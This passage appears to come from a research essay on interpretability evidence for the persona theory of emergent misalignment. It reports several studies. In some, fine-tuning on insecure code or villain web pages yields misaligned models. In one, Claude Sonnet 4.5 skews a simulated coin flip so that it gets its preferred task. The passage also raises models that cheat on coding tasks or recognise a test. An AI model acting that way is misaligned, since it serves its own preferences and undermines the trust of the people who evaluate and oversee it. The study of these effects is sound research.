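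These lines of evidence are only partly independent. The GPT-4o feature helps explain the generalization result, so it isn't separate evidence. Marks and colleagues also warn that features reused from earlier training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better than it is. The behavioral examples are the weakest evidence, since any model trained on human writing might say "our ancestors". The effect of asking for insecure code is more informative, because if bad code simply damaged the model, we would expect harm whether or not the code was requested.

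*Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes work equally well before and after assistant training, and counts this as support. But any theory in which that training leaves most representations intact would predict the same result.

Behavior unlike that of any person or character would count against the persona theory. For example, when asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect, then said it was correct. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying but failing to portray a consistent character. That is plausible, but if any odd behavior can be explained as a failed portrayal, behavior can hardly contradict the theory. Schulz and Scheuber recommend testing persona explanations with interventions for which rival explanations predict different results.

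An experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how hard this is. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt in which a user flips a coin to decide whether the Assistant gets a task it likes or one about poisoning a city's water. The model had to complete the *user's* sentence announcing the result. In one version, it completed the sentence with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. The model it was trained from typically gave each outcome about 50%. This is evidence against treating the finished model as a neutral simulator, but it doesn't settle why the results differ. The model could have goals of its own, the Assistant's traits could leak into other text, or the model could expect stories to turn out well for the Assistant. Critics consider persona theory incomplete, as in the post *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, and Marks and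 colleagues are unsure how much it explains.

### Two tests of persona selection

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues examined emergent misalignment in four open-weight models. They selected 126 sparse autoencoder features that training on harmful advice had strengthened or weakened. Steering with 25 of them made ordinary models give misaligned but coherent answers. Random features almost never did this in the three models for which they report a comparison.

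Many of these features responded strongly to web pages about villains and domination. If misalignment comes from selecting an existing character, training on such pages might produce it. Vetter and colleagues trained models on cleaned-up versions of the pages, presented as an assistant's replies to suitable prompts. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, and about a third of that model's answers were incoherent. Training on new question-and-answer pairs that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same pages produced up to 10.4% misalignment, with less than 10% incoherence. In the model that reached 10.4%, pairs based on random pages produced 4.0% misalignment.

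Both the content of the pages and the form of the training data therefore matter. Persona selection didn't clearly predict this, but it can accommodate it, because a web page is an odd reply to a question and may reveal little about who is replying.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. They had models play 100 personas while answering a moral questionnaire. GPT-4o chose the ends of the rating scale 19% of the time before training, 48% after training on secure code, and 73% after training on insecure code. Its answers in each role also became less repeatable.

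They then checked the activations of Qwen3-235B. Shifting every persona equally toward a darker character would not change the number of directions along which personas vary. But at the last layer, the effective number of directions fell by 10.5% after insecure-code training, about 7 percentage points more than after secure-code training. This is evidence against a simple shift, though it doesn't rule out a more complex form of selection. Averaged over all layers, the difference was only about half a percentage point, so the change may mostly affect how the model produces answers.

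*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) found that a model narrowly trained on consequentialist examples, which judge acts by their results, agreed more with consequentialist beliefs than with rule-based ones. This result is hard to explain by damage alone. Training can apparently select a fairly specific character, even if harmful training also makes characters less distinct.

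### Four patterns of disagreement

When a probe and a model's behavior disagree, researchers usually don't have full theories to compare, but they can list the likely explanations and choose a test that distinguishes between them.

| Pattern | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior present, no internal signal | The measure misses the representation; something else causes the behavior | Try the measure on models trained to have the construct, then trace what the behavior depends on |
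| Internal signal, no behavior | The measure tracks a correlate; the model doesn't use the information; a response habit hides it; the model recognizes a test | Vary only the correlate; examine output probabilities; steer along the direction; inhibit test recognition |
| Steering works, removal does nothing | The model doesn't normally rely on the direction; other layers or directions carry the same information; the steering dose was unnatural | Steer at the natural dose; remove the information at several layers and confirm that it is gone |
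| Two internal methods conflict | One is unreliable; each depends on its own prompts; one measures representation and the other use | Repeat both with new wordings, then compare them on models with a known, trained-in property |

Vetter and colleagues' results include two conflicts. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 didn't reliably suppress it in misaligned models, perhaps because training had produced misalignment in another way. The amount that training changed a feature's activity also didn't predict how well steering with that feature worked. These two measurements can disagree without either being wrong, because the change in activity measures what training altered, while steering tests what can alter behavior.

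### One conflict from start to finish

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines a signal without matching behavior. A model had to judge whether items were valid and answered "yes" every time. Its answers suggested that it couldn't tell valid items from invalid ones, but internally it could rank them well. There are at least three possible explanations:

1. The model has the information but doesn't use it to answer.
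2. The information affects the output, but a strong tendency to say "yes" hides it.
3. The internal measure tracks something that merely correlates with validity.

The second explanation predicts that the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" will be higher for valid items, even if the difference is always positive. The study found this. The whole distribution lay 4.6 standard deviations above the point where the answer would change to "no", and moving the cutoff to a fitted value raised accuracy to 81%. A single cutoff can't create a ranking, so the information must already have reached the output. This counts against the first explanation.

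If the problem is the cutoff, accuracy should also change when a new wording makes the model more or less inclined to say "yes". The study tested this in 90 configurations that varied the model, phrasing, answer labels and order of options. Accuracy was lower the further the distribution was from the cutoff (rank correlation −0.93).

Behavioral tests alone could have shown that some wordings work better. The logits show why, so there is no need to assume that the model is hiding what it knows. But they don't rule out the third explanation. Testing it would require items where validity doesn't match its likely correlates, such as plausibility.

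### When is a missing signal strong evidence?

A method's failure to find a construct is informative only if the method would probably have found it had it been present. The table shows how likely the construct still is after a method finds nothing, assuming the method gives a false positive in 5% of cases where the construct is absent.

| Share of real cases the method detects | Starting from even odds | Starting from 4 to 1 because of behavior |
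|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34% | 68% |
| 80% | 17% | 46% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% |

If behavior already supports the construct, a null result from a method that misses half of all cases shouldn't change a researcher's mind. Miss rates that high are realistic. Chalmers notes that sparse autoencoder features for Claude 3 Sonnet covered just over half of London's boroughs, though the model presumably had information about the others too. A probe can also miss a construct because it reads the wrong layer or token, or because its training prompts were nothing like the task.

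A null result from an interpretability method is much stronger evidence when researchers have measured the method's detection rate in the same setting. A probe that detects desperation in stories may miss it during a coding task, so researchers should measure the rate on coding tasks, using models trained to have a known disposition. Null results from several methods are also more convincing than a null result from one, provided the methods tend to miss different cases.

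Identifying another cause is better still. A model might cheat while its "desperate" score is low. If researchers can trace the cheating to a shortage of options, as the situational-context hypothesis predicts, they have positive evidence for a different explanation and don't have to rely on the low score alone.
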